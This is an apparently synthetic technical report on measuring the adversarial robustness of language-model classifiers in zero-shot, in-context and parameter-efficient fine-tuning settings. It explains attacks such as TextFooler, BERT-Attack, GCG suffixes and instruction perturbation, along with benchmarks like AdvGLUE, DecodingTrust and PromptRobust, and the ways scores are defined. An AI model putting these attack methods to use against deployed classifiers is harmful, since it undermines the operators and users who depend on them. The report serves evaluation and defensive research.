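# Measuring the adversarial robustness of language models in zero-shot, in-context and parameter-efficient fine-tuning settings

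## Adversarial inputs and the three ways of giving a model a task

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into. There are three ways, or learning regimes, to give a model a task such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative: write an instruction, add labelled examples to the instruction, or train a small set of weights on task data. The resulting classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that it still answers correctly when someone alters its input to make it fail. Researchers measure this by running attacks and counting how many correct answers remain correct. The regimes expose different things to an attacker, so a count from one does not necessarily hold for the others.

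### A changed review and a flipped label

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) tested an attack called TextFooler on a small recurrent network trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. One review included the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". A person would still label the sentence negative, but the network's label changed to positive.

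For a classifier $F$, a text $X$ and an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$, Jin and colleagues require two things of an adversarial example:

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity of the two texts, from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. The formula has no term for the correct label, so evaluators usually add the condition that the model classified the example correctly before the attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) do this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, because a wrong answer on any other example might reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness.

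The similarity condition is more problematic. TextFooler approximates it by turning both texts into vectors with a separate neural network and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is a rough measure of whether they mean the same thing. When Jin and colleagues had human judges label a sample of 100 altered film reviews, the labels agreed with those for the originals 92% of the time. But one of their sample attacks changes "melrose place", the title of a television series, to "melrose spot", which doesn't refer to anything in particular.

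Later audits found far more invalid examples. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to a standard set of language tasks and found that about 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four word-substitution attacks and found that 96 to 99% of their examples failed to preserve meaning. Part of the gap probably comes from the tests, since Jin and colleagues asked whether whole sentences were still similar, Wang and colleagues required four of five annotators to agree on the original label, and Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual word swaps. If an altered review really does read differently, a model that changes its label has made no mistake, but the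 change is counted as one and the robustness score comes out too low.

### The threat model and the attacks

A threat model is a description of what the attacker can change, see and query, and how much. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes the two usual levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change at each point of the input. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the predicted label, often with a confidence score. Some attackers corrupt the classifier during training by altering its data, while others craft inputs for a classifier that is already trained. Four attacks recur in the experiments on robustness, all of the second kind.

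TextBugger makes small edits to the words that most affect the prediction. It inserts a space, deletes a letter, swaps two adjacent letters, or substitutes a look-alike character ("foolish" becomes "fo0lish"). It can also replace a whole word with one of similar meaning, but later work mostly uses its character edits.

TextFooler replaces whole words with synonyms. It first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the deletion lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It then goes down the list, trying synonyms until the classifier's prediction changes.

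*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same plan but takes its candidate replacements from BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words. The replacements therefore fit the surrounding sentence, not just the word they replace.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack from 2023, appends a suffix to the original text. Howe and colleagues ran it on classifiers with a ten-token suffix. Each round computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens, uses it to shortlist single-token changes, and keeps the best one. The suffix usually reads as gibberish, so the attack meets the similarity condition in a different sense, because the review's own wording is unchanged and a human reader can ignore the suffix.

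A threat model also specifies how much access the attacker has. Li, Ma and colleagues reported that, against a BERT classifier trained on long film reviews, TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per review and BERT-Attack needed 454. Capping queries at a few hundred would make both attacks less effective, especially TextFooler. GCG doesn't need to query a service repeatedly, but it does need the model's weights.

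TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack date from 2018 to 2020 and targeted classifiers trained for one task, which had no prompt to attack. When a model works from a prompt, an attacker may be able to alter the instruction and the examples as well as the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore list the quality of the task description and of the examples among the factors a robustness evaluation has to consider.

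### One prediction rule with different arguments

Let $x$ be the review, $I$ the instruction, and $\theta_0$ the base checkpoint, the set of weights from which all three regimes start. In the zero-shot regime the model gets the instruction and the input and nothing else:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid I, x;\, \theta_0)$$

For the review above, $I$ might be "Is this film review positive or negative?" The classifier compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word and returns the more probable word. The model has not been trained on film reviews, apart from any in its original training text.

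In-context learning (ICL) adds a list of demonstrations $D = \big((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)\big)$ to the prompt:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid I, D, x;\, \theta_0)$$

Now the prompt might also contain "A warm and funny film: positive" and "Two hours I will never get back: negative", followed by the review about contrived situations. The weights are still $\theta_0$. This regime is also called *few-shot*, or *one-shot* when $K = 1$. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, drew the demonstrations at random from each task's training set. It typically used 10 to 100, as many as fit in the model's 2,048-token window.

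Sources use the term "in-context learning" differently. In the GPT-3 paper it can cover an instruction with no demonstrations, while *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often keep the term for cases where the model seems to learn a new task from the prompt. It is also unsettled whether any learning happens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists accounts of in-context learning as Bayesian inference, gradient descent and linear regression, among others. This report uses the term to mean putting at least one labelled example in the prompt without changing the model's weights, which doesn't depend on any of these accounts.

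Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) moves the labelled examples out of the prompt and into training. A training run on, say, 20,000 labelled reviews produces a small set of weights $\Phi$, and these modify the model:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid I, x;\, \theta_0 + \Delta(\Phi))$$

At test time, the model receives the review about contrived situations with a short instruction or a fixed template and no examples. (Some experimenters, including Howe and colleagues, drop the label words and fit a new output layer that scores only the two classes.) Full fine-tuning works the same way, except that training can change every weight.

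So there are three different functions of $x$, all built on the same $\theta_0$. Replacing "contrived" with "engineered" may change the prediction of one without changing the other two. TextFooler, run separately on each, may also choose different words to replace, because it ranks words using the classifier's confidence scores. The classifiers also differ in accuracy before any attack. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with many.

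The GPT-3 paper contains an early guess about how the regimes would compare. It says zero-shot prompting has "potential for robustness" and warns that fine-tuning may exploit spurious features of the training data, which are accidental regularities that predict the label in one dataset and nowhere else. The reasoning is plausible because a model that has never trained on a review dataset cannot have learned that dataset's quirks. But the argument only covers natural differences between datasets, not an attacker who searches for wording that makes the model fail.

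### LoRA and the other parameter-efficient methods

Most recent PEFT experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ with $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns and learn a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{n_{\text{out}} \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n_{\text{in}}}$$

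The rank $r$ is much smaller than either dimension of $W_0$. For an input $u$, the layer now computes $W_0 u + BAu$ instead of $W_0 u$, with the second term scaled by a constant. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model is initially identical to the base checkpoint.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained weights as $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8:

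$$8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536 \qquad \text{against} \qquad 4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

That is 256 times fewer, or about 0.4% as many. The reduction can be larger over a whole model, because LoRA doesn't have to adapt every matrix. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix at rank 4, which cut the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

A model fine-tuned with LoRA may behave quite differently from the original, even though it has few new weights. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which $BA$ can alter a layer's output, but not the size of the change. LoRA averaged 87.2 on the GLUE language tasks with RoBERTa-base, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning in earlier work, but both scores come from unaltered inputs and so don't measure adversarial robustness.

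Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, use an older method than LoRA and insert small new layers, called adapters, into a frozen network. Each adapter reduces a vector of $d$ numbers to $m$, applies a nonlinear function and expands it back, which takes $2md + d + m$ weights. With $d = 4096$ and $m = 8$ that makes 69,640, nearly the same as the LoRA example. The main difference is the nonlinear function, which prevents an adapter from being merged into the existing weights, so it remains an extra step in the computation. With LoRA, an engineer can add $BA$ into $W_0$ after training and get a model of the original shape and speed. Hu and colleagues found that adapters slowed GPT-2 medium by 20 to 30% on short single inputs.

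Prefix tuning leaves the model's layers unchanged and trains a sequence of vectors placed in front of the input at every layer. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, describe these vectors as "virtual tokens" because they don't correspond to real words. The method needs to train only about 0.1% of the parameters. Soft prompts are a simpler version. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, train vectors at the input layer only. Soft prompts have very few parameters but need a large model to work well. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to PEFT methods, they become comparable with full fine-tuning when the model has around ten billion parameters.

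The expression $\theta_0 + \Delta(\Phi)$ is exact for LoRA but a looser shorthand for the other PEFT methods. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for these methods, uses a notation that covers all of them, writing the frozen and trained weights as a pair, $\{\Theta, \Phi\}$. Prefixes and soft prompts could also be written as $p(y \mid \Phi, x;\, \theta_0)$, with the trained vectors in place of the demonstrations. These vectors act through the context, as demonstrations do in ICL, but they are trained, as LoRA's weights are. A robustness result for LoRA may therefore not carry over to prefixes and soft prompts, even though the literature classes them all as PEFT.

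### What each regime fixes and exposes

A zero-shot experiment has one obvious free choice, the wording of the instruction. ICL adds the choice and order of the demonstrations. PEFT replaces those with random variation in training, which can be large. Houlsby and colleagues found training unstable enough that they ran it five times with different random seeds and kept the model that did best on validation data. Attacking only that model does not show how robust the other four are. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) reports a similar problem with prefixes, citing Li and Liang's finding that with little training data, prefixes are more sensitive to their starting values than prompts made of real words.

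White-box access also requires different information in each regime. Anyone with an openly released $\theta_0$ can compute gradients for a zero-shot classifier if they know the instruction. For ICL they also need the demonstrations, and for PEFT they need $\Phi$. Without $\Phi$, GCG optimises its suffix against a different function from the deployed one, which makes this a transfer attack, built on one system and applied to another.

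| Regime | Held fixed | Varies from run to run | What an attacker can reach | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Base checkpoint $\theta_0$ | Wording of the instruction | The input; the instruction, if outsiders can write to that part of the prompt | How well does the base checkpoint resist attack under this instruction? |
| In-context learning | Base checkpoint $\theta_0$ | Wording; choice and order of demonstrations | The input; the instruction; the demonstrations, if they come from a source open to outsiders | How well does the base checkpoint resist attack with these demonstrations in its prompt? |
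| PEFT | Base checkpoint $\theta_0$, with trained weights $\Phi$ added | Random seed; rank or size of the added part; training data | The input; the training data, before or during training; $\Phi$ itself, if its owner publishes it | How well does the product of this training run resist attack? |

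## How a robustness score is computed, and how the choice changes the ranking

An experimenter who attacks zero-shot, ICL and PEFT classifiers gets two lists of answers from each, one for the original test inputs and one for the altered ones. Several formulas can turn these two lists into a robustness score. The choice of formula can change which regime looks most robust, as can the source of the altered inputs and how the experimenter handles replies that aren't labels.

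### The formulas

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the test inputs, $y_i$ the correct label of $x_i$, and $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ its altered version. Clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ are the shares of inputs that a classifier $F$ labels correctly without and with the attack:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[F(x_i) = y_i], \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[F(x_i^{\text{adv}}) = y_i]$$

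The absolute drop is the difference between them, and the relative drop expresses that difference as a share of clean accuracy:

$$\text{absolute drop} = C - R, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{C - R}{C}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) usually means something slightly different. It considers only the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and gives the share of them that the attack turned wrong:

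$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[F(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ F(x_i^{\text{adv}}) \neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[F(x_i) = y_i]}$$

An attacker who works directly on the classifier has no reason to touch an input that it already gets wrong. That input stays wrong, and the ASR equals the relative drop. With a fixed set of altered inputs the two can come apart, because an edit sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one by luck. If this happens on a share $G$ of all inputs, then

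$$\text{relative drop} = \text{ASR} - \frac{G}{C}$$

With $C = 70\%$ and $G = 5\%$, the relative drop is about 7 percentage points lower than the ASR.

Papers use the name "attack success rate" for several of these quantities. Howe and colleagues use it for the restricted version above. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, use it for the relative drop. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, use it for the absolute drop in recall on the class that the attacker wants to hide, for example the drop in the share of toxic comments that a filter catches. They object to the restricted version because a weak classifier gets many inputs wrong, and excluding those inputs misstates how useful the attack is.

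*DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, defines the attack success rate as $1 - R$, which also counts mistakes the model would have made without the attack. GPT-4 labelled about 87.6% of the unaltered inputs correctly, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 12%.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one attack on one test set, where every input belongs to the class the attacker wants to hide, so that the definition in He and colleagues applies.

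| Score | Zero-shot | ICL | PEFT | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 70% | 90% | 95% | – |
| Robust accuracy | 49% | 54% | 57% | PEFT |
| 1 − robust accuracy (ASR in *DecodingTrust*) | 51% | 46% | 43% | PEFT |
| Absolute drop, in points (ASR in He and colleagues) | 21 | 36 | 38 | Zero-shot |
| Relative drop (ASR in Yu and colleagues) | 30% | 40% | 40% | Zero-shot |

The zero-shot setting ranks best by relative drop but worst by robust accuracy. Its attack success rate is 21%, 30% or 51%, depending on the definition used.

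All of these scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. Robust accuracy suits someone who runs a review site and expects attacks, because they want as many correct labels as possible. The relative drop measures the share of its original accuracy that a classifier loses under attack. It is a poor basis for choosing a classifier, since a program that labels everything "positive" has a relative drop of zero.

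Restricting the ASR to initially correct inputs doesn't make the comparison fair either, because each regime is then tested on a different set of inputs. The 70 in every 100 inputs that the zero-shot classifier gets right are probably the easier ones, with plain wording and an obvious label. The ICL classifier gets 20 more right, and many of those are likely to be borderline cases where a small edit can change the prediction.

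Suppose that the ICL and PEFT classifiers also get those same 70 inputs right, and that the attack breaks 21 of the 70 in every regime. Suppose it also breaks 15 of the 20 extra inputs that ICL gets right, and 17 of the 25 extra inputs that PEFT gets right. The totals then match the table (21 + 15 = 36 and 21 + 17 = 38), even though the three regimes are equally robust on the inputs they share. Zero-shot looks better only because it had already failed on the hard inputs before the attack.

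Reversals also happen in published results. *DecodingTrust* tested several wordings of the instruction on GPT-3.5. With a short task description, average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 67.4% under attack. With a more explicit one, it fell from 74.2% to 63.2%. The short description gives higher robust accuracy, but the explicit one gives a smaller absolute drop (11.0 points against 11.8). The relative drops are almost identical.

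### Static test sets and adaptive attacks

The formulas don't specify where $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ comes from. It may come from a static test set, which contains adversarial inputs that someone made once against another model and that evaluators reuse on every model. It may also come from an adaptive attack, which creates new inputs against the system being tested. The GCG experiments of Howe and colleagues are adaptive because they optimise a separate suffix for each input on the classifier they are measuring.

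Static sets are cheap to run. *DecodingTrust* spent about $146 to run GPT-4 once on 42,017 altered inputs, whereas TextFooler or BERT-Attack may need hundreds of queries for a single input. Every model is also tested on the same text, so people only have to check the labels once. However, a high score may mean that the classifier is robust, or only that it makes different mistakes from the model used to build the examples.

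Scores can differ greatly depending on whether the attacker can query the classifier. He et al. found that older attacks such as TextFooler succeeded at most a few percent of the time against ICL classifiers that the attacker could not query. When Yu et al. ran TextFooler with queries, it removed 44% of an ICL classifier's accuracy on film reviews. The two studies used different models and score definitions, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of queries. Still, a success rate of a few percent without queries would be weak evidence that an ICL classifier can resist TextFooler.

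### How AdvGLUE was made

Adversarial GLUE, or AdvGLUE, is the static set that most of the later work builds on. Wang and colleagues made it in 2021 as follows:

1. They took inputs from the development sets of five GLUE tasks: film-review sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), and three tasks about how two texts relate (MNLI, QNLI and RTE). They sampled 1,000 inputs from each of the larger sets.
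2. They fine-tuned three surrogates, models that stand in for the attacker's real target. These were a BERT, a RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) and an ensemble of RoBERTas.
3. They ran eight automatic attacks, of which five change words and three alter sentence structure. TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack are among the five.
4. They kept an example only if it fooled the other two surrogates as well as the one it was made against.
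5. They discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. For each sentence-level attack they kept the examples most similar to the originals.
6. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. It stayed if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original.
7. They added two kinds of example without filtering, on the grounds that these were valid already. One kind appends a distraction, such as a random web link or the words "and true is true". The other comes from people or hand-written templates.

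The unfiltered additions make up about a third of AdvGLUE's test items (1,760 of 4,978), so humans have checked less of the benchmark than its reputation suggests.

The filtering figures also qualify the claim that about 90% of automatically generated examples are invalid. Later work repeats this claim, including *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes a method for building a similar benchmark in Tibetan. Wang and colleagues report that around 60 to 80% of the examples failed the automatic checks, because they transferred poorly between surrogates or had too many changed words. Of the examples that reached the annotators, roughly 30 to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and another 20 to 30% because the label had changed. Most of the examples that people checked were therefore bad, but some of those removed automatically may have been valid, such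 as an example that fooled BERT but not RoBERTa.

The transfer filter also selects inputs that fool fine-tuned relatives of BERT, so those models are bound to score badly. A BERT trained with a different random seed from the surrogate averaged 33.7% accuracy and scored below random guessing on every task. ELECTRA, a fine-tuned model of a different design, fell from 93.2% to 41.7%, so the examples transfer to other fine-tuned models.

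Running AdvGLUE on a prompted model is therefore a transfer attack from fine-tuned models, and it probably overstates the prompted model's robustness. *DecodingTrust* compared zero-shot GPT-3.5 with the best model on AdvGLUE's leaderboard, which is for models trained on GLUE data. Their robust accuracies were close, at 67.4% and 65.8%, but GPT-3.5 had dropped only 11.8 points from its clean accuracy, compared with 26.9 for the leaderboard model. The examples had been selected to break fine-tuned models and nobody had tuned them against GPT-3.5, so the smaller drop doesn't show that prompting is less fragile than fine-tuning.

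The two models may have been tested on different questions. *DecodingTrust* lists 738 AdvGLUE prompts in its cost accounts, the same number as in the public development set. Leaderboard models are scored on the hidden test set, which has 4,978 questions.

### How AdvGLUE++ was made

*DecodingTrust* addressed the mismatch by building a second set, AdvGLUE++, against models that work from prompts. It starts from the same five tasks and sampled inputs. The surrogates are three open models from 2023: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, all built by further training Meta's LLaMA on instructions or conversations. Five word-level attacks search for edits using the probability that the surrogate gives to each candidate label after the prompt, rather than a classifier's output scores.

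GPT-4's robust accuracy was 78.2% on AdvGLUE and 55.6% on the examples made against Alpaca. GPT-3.5's fell from 67.4% to 49.2%. Part of each drop must come from the better-matched surrogates, but wrong labels may also contribute, because the paper's main text describes no human check of the new examples.

The Alpaca examples for the duplicate-question task seem likely to have wrong labels. GPT-4 scored 92.2% on the task in AdvGLUE but only 23.1% on the Alpaca examples, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Changing one word can easily turn a duplicate into a different question, so GPT-4 may often have been marked wrong for judging the altered text correctly. AdvGLUE's filters also rejected about 96% of the automatic examples for this task, more than for any other.

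Evaluators have kept reusing the set. *aiXamine* (2025) describes a platform for testing language models. According to the platform's *SST2* documentation page, one of its tests gives a model film-review sentences altered with the *DecodingTrust* method and reports the share it labels correctly. For a model released in 2026, this is a transfer attack from much weaker models three years older.

Scores from different static sets are also hard to compare. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, reported scores for Llama-2-7B of 44.1% on AdvGLUE++ and 70.7% on PromptRobust, which alters the instruction instead of the input. The study is small, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 27-point gap between two tests of adversarial robustness.

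### Attack budget and label validity

Any attack looks stronger with a larger budget. AdvGLUE caps changes at 15% of the words, or three words in a sentence of twenty, and a different cap would have produced a different test. Howe and colleagues found that ASR rises smoothly as the attacker uses more computation. They also chose different attack strengths for different tasks to keep scores away from 0 and 100%, so a higher ASR on one of their tasks doesn't mean models are less robust on that task.

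With a budget of zero, each regime in the invented example would keep its clean accuracy, and PEFT would be far ahead. As the budget grows, the three robust accuracies fall at different speeds and may cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. For this reason, some papers also report the average share of words edited and the number of queries per input.

The other condition is that the edit must leave the correct label unchanged. Howe and colleagues guaranteed this by construction for two of their tasks and checked a random sample by hand for the others. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, 2023) tested the assumption for five attacks on 19 fine-tuned models by having GPT-4 relabel altered versions of 100 examples per task. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, three of the attacks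 changed the true label about 40% of the time. On news topics, the attacks changed it 11 to 32% of the time. These rates are rough because GPT-4 was itself wrong on an estimated 10 to 20% of examples.

Gupta and colleagues proposed a stricter attack success rate (ASR), under which an attack succeeds only if it flips a correct prediction, leaves the true label unchanged and evades a detector that screens for adversarial text. By this measure, TextFooler's success rate against a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. The drop is weaker evidence against TextFooler than it seems, because the detector was trained on TextFooler's output.

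Invalid examples may lower some regimes' scores more than others. TextFooler stops as soon as the prediction changes, so a classifier whose prediction doesn't change after the first few substitutions receives a more heavily edited text. The most robust regime therefore probably faces the largest share of examples whose meaning has changed. Without a check that the original labels still apply, its score would be understated the most.

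### Turning a reply into a label

A PEFT classifier with a new output layer always returns one of the allowed labels, but a prompted model writes text, so the evaluator has to decide which label, if any, the text counts as. Yu and colleagues avoid this by taking the most probable label word, which requires access to the model's probabilities. *DecodingTrust* instead used the model's written replies and recorded how often the model gave an answer that the prompt had not offered.

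Attacks can raise the rate of invalid answers. Under the most detailed of the three prompts, GPT-3.5 gave invalid answers to 2.6% of the clean inputs and 9.8% of the AdvGLUE inputs. It often replied that the sentence was jumbled or made no sense. GPT-4 was more likely to call a film review "neutral", which was not one of the options.

GPT-3.5's accuracy under that prompt fell from 78.5% to 64.1%, a drop of 14.4 points. If those figures count the invalid answers as errors, excluding them would raise accuracy to roughly 80.6% and 71.0% and shrink the drop by a third. It isn't obvious which treatment is better. A spam filter that reports a message as gibberish has arguably worked correctly, and the stricter ASR of Gupta and colleagues would count a detected attack as a failed one. In tests with harmful requests, the scoring is reversed because refusing is the correct answer. For these tests,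 Howe and colleagues used a second model to judge whether the first had complied.

How refusals are scored can also change a comparison between regimes, even without an attacker. *DecodingTrust* gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions about the news of 2020. The model refused to answer 15.9% of them with no demonstrations, but only 1.3% with five. Zero-shot and ICL accuracy are nearly tied, at 73.5% and 72.1%, if refusals count as errors, but zero-shot leads by 87.3% to 73.0% if they are left out.

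## Zero-shot: attacks on the input and on the instruction

A zero-shot classifier consists of only a model and an instruction, so it is the easiest of the three to set up and test. An attacker can alter the input, or the instruction if they have access to it. Most studies of zero-shot robustness test only one of these attacks, and a good score against one is weak evidence of robustness to the other.

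### From an instruction to a score

The evaluator first chooses an instruction. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used several per task, including "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'", which is followed by the film review. The evaluator then fixes a rule for turning replies into labels, measures accuracy on the unaltered prompts, runs the attack, and measures accuracy again with the same rule.

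The two kinds of attack solve different search problems. Let $\mathcal{L}(I, x, y)$ be the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability, and let $\mathcal{C}(\cdot)$ be the set of edits that the threat model allows. Then:

$$x_i^{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}(I, x', y_i), \qquad I^{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{I' \in \mathcal{C}(I)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(I', x_i, y_i)$$

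An attack on the input requires a separate search for each review, and each altered review causes at most one mistake. When the attack is on the instruction, a single search over the whole test set produces an altered instruction that can cause a mistake on every review.

A zero-shot test has no demonstrations or training run to vary, but the score still depends on the wording of the instruction, the model's post-training, and whether the model has already seen the test set. Post-training is further training on instructions, conversations and human preferences that turns a raw text predictor into a chat model. It is already part of $\theta_0$ when the test begins.

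Test-set exposure is the hardest of these to check. The GLUE sentences and most of their labels have been online since 2018. Zhang and colleagues point out that evaluators could test earlier models on carefully designed data, whereas a large language model has already trained on a vast amount of text.

Exposure to the test data in training would probably bias the two kinds of test in opposite directions. An attack on the instruction leaves the review intact, so a model that has memorised the review's label may still give it and look robust. An attack on the input changes the review, so memorisation raises clean accuracy more than robust accuracy and makes the drop in accuracy look too large. Zhu and colleagues suggest memorisation as one reason why some models withstand altered instructions, but don't test the idea.

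### Altering the instruction

*PromptRobust* applies seven attacks to the instruction, at four levels:

- **Characters:** TextBugger and a similar attack, DeepWordBug, introduce typos.
- **Words:** TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words with similar ones.
- **Sentences:** two attacks append irrelevant text, such as "and true is true" or a random string of letters and digits.
- **Meaning:** the researchers wrote versions of the instruction in six other languages and translated them back into English, which gives slightly odd phrasing.

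The benchmark covers eight tasks and 13 datasets, from sentiment and grammar to translation and mathematics. For each kind of prompt, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions and attacked the three that worked best. A single search takes about 100 passes through the data, so they used samples of it, with at most 200 items per GLUE dataset for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Their score, the performance drop rate (PDR), is the relative drop in accuracy when the altered instruction replaces the original. For translation and reading comprehension, they use a quality score instead of accuracy.

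Word replacements lowered performance the most, by about a third on average. (The paper's introduction gives 39%, but its results give 33%.) Typos and back-translation each lowered it by about a fifth, and appended text by 11 to 12%. These averages combine zero-shot prompts with prompts that contain three demonstrations. Across all seven attacks, performance fell by about a third with zero-shot prompts, more than with the prompts that contain demonstrations.

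Performance drops varied far more between models than between attacks. The average drop was 8% for Flan-UL2 and GPT-4, 13% for Flan-T5-large, 18% for ChatGPT, 51% for Llama-2-13B-chat and 69% for Vicuna-13B. GPT-4's figure isn't comparable with the rest, because the researchers could not afford to attack it directly and reused instructions made against ChatGPT. Altered instructions transferred badly between the other models, and some raised the accuracy of the model they were transferred to.

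The figures for Vicuna and Llama-2 have a different problem, which is that the models scored far below chance on some tasks even with unaltered instructions. Vicuna averaged 21% on film reviews and Llama-2 averaged 15% on QNLI, both two-way tasks where guessing would give about 50%. A model can score that far below chance only if it reverses the labels or, more plausibly, if most of its replies contain no usable label. Zhu and colleagues attacked the best instructions, so the starting points were higher than these averages. Still, much of the drop probably reflects how easily the models stop answering in the required format, rather than how easily they mistake a bad review for a good one.

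The same thing seems to have happened to GPT-4 when the researchers combined altered instructions with AdvGLUE's altered inputs. Its accuracy on those inputs was 66.9% with clean instructions and 10.7% with instructions altered by TextFooler. On film reviews, instructions altered by BERT-Attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Some of the altered instructions are also bad instructions. Five evaluators judged at least 85% of a sample acceptable, but one they accepted reads "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", which contains no request for a solution. One they rejected has the model "pause between" the two labels. Leaving out the rejected instructions hardly changed the results, and word replacements still lowered performance by about 30%.

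It isn't obvious who would carry out such an attack. The operator of a spam filter writes the instruction, and spammers can't edit it. Zhu and colleagues say they aimed to imitate the typos and odd phrasings of ordinary users. But their search selects the most damaging edits it can find, so an operator should expect an accidental typo to cause a drop much smaller than a third.

In *PromptRobust*, Zhu and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on film reviews and found that the chat version did better under attack. The two models share their architecture and pre-training, so post-training probably explains the difference. It is less clear what post-training improved. Llama-2-7B had not been trained to follow instructions, and a model that follows the clean instruction poorly is likely to struggle when the instruction is garbled. Post-training also doesn't guarantee robustness,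 since Vicuna had some too and did worst of all.

The small drops for Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 need similar caution. Google fine-tuned both models on Flan, a large collection of labelled tasks written as instructions, which includes GLUE tasks. The evaluation was zero-shot only in the sense that the prompts contained no demonstrations, since both models had already been trained on these tasks in many different wordings.

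### Repairing an altered instruction

Since an operator can check an instruction before using it, errors in the instruction should be easier to fix than errors in the input. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to fix instruction errors. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large on three GLUE tasks, with six zero-shot instructions per task. DeepWordBug changed "Evaluate" to "Evaluane", for example, and TextFooler changed "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Estimating the emotion". Neither attack could change the label words. Without any fix, the models lost 17.4% of their accuracy under TextFooler and 7.7% under DeepWordBug.

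| Remedy | How it works | Change in average PDR |
|---|---|---|
| Self-denoising | The model restores the instruction before using it | 41.7% lower |
| Iterative self-denoising | The same, up to five times | 44.3% lower |
| Fine-tuned iterative self-denoising | The same, after LoRA training on pairs of altered and clean text | 59.2% lower |
| Representation alignment | LoRA training makes the model's internal vectors for altered and clean instructions similar | 33.8% lower |
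| Instruction ensembling | The model writes several versions, and the majority label wins | 33.3% lower |
| Perplexity smoothing | A search swaps words to make the instruction more probable as text | 16.3% higher |

Self-denoising cut the drop from typos from 7.7% to 1.6%, but the drop from TextFooler only from 17.4% to 13.0%. This makes sense because a typo is visibly an error, while "Estimating the emotion of the given text" looks like something an operator might have meant. Perplexity smoothing may have failed for a related reason, since the most probable wording is not necessarily the original.

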